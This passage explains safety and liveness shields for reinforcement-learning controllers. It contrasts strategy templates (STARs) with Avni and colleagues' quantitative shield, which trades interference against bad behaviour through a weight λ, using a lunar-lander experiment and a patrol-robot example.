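The safety shield kept the lander from leaving the area or landing beside the pad, but it didn't steer it towards the pad. The large improvement with STARs is encouraging because the model was so crude. However, the theorems don't apply to such a model, the result depended on a good choice of η, and landing is a task that finishes. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about endless tasks in continuous environments.

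STARs can also change during operation. If an actuator fails, the shield can mark the actions that use it as unsafe. If the operator adds a goal, an algorithm combines the old and new templates, and the guarantee still holds as long as the agent is in the winning region for all the goals together. *Quantitative Strategy Templates* (2025) extends templates to goals about energy and long-run average payoff, so a template could also cover a robot's battery use.

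### When the shield should step in

A safety shield can wait until the last step at which it can still prevent a violation, but a shield for liveness has no such clear moment to intervene. If it sends the robot to the charger after ten idle steps, the robot might have gone by itself at the eleventh, and the same problem arises however long the shield waits. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes this as the main difficulty of shielding for liveness.

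STARs respond by raising the pressure gradually. Avni and colleagues had proposed a different answer in 2019, which puts a price on both mistakes. Their quantitative shield uses two scores. One measures how badly the system behaves, such as the average length of the queues at a traffic light, and the other measures how often the shield changes the controller's action. With a weight λ between 0 and 1, the shield minimises the expected value of

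λ · interference + (1 − λ) · bad behaviour

An algorithm computes the shield by solving a game on a probabilistic model of the environment. It treats the controller as an opponent, so the shield works for any controller. The shield is a table that assigns an action to each pair of state and proposed action.

Whether such a shield enforces liveness depends on λ. Suppose the patrol robot always wants to wait. Each step away from the goal adds 1 point to the behaviour score, and each override adds 1 point to the interference score. If the shield never intervenes, the average cost is 1 − λ. If it always replaces waiting with the detour, the robot spends two of every three steps at the start, and the shield overrides it on both. Both scores then average 2/3 per step, so the average cost is 2/3 for any λ. When λ is above 1/3, the shield that never intervenes has the lower average cost, and it lets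 the robot wait forever.

An engineer can avoid this by setting a high enough penalty for failure, and Avni and colleagues built traffic-light shields with worst-case liveness guarantees. With STARs, the guarantee doesn't depend on such a penalty, because the counter eventually outweighs any preference for waiting. Anand and colleagues also note that the earlier shield has a fixed strength, doesn't use the probabilities in a learned policy, and can't adapt when the task or the environment's graph changes. They couldn't compare the two methods experimentally because the earlier tool wasn't publicly available.

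Quantitative shields remain useful when delay does harm that the engineer can measure, as with waiting cars. For a robot that only has to keep returning to its charger, a template is simpler because the engineer doesn't have to decide how many overrides a visit is worth.
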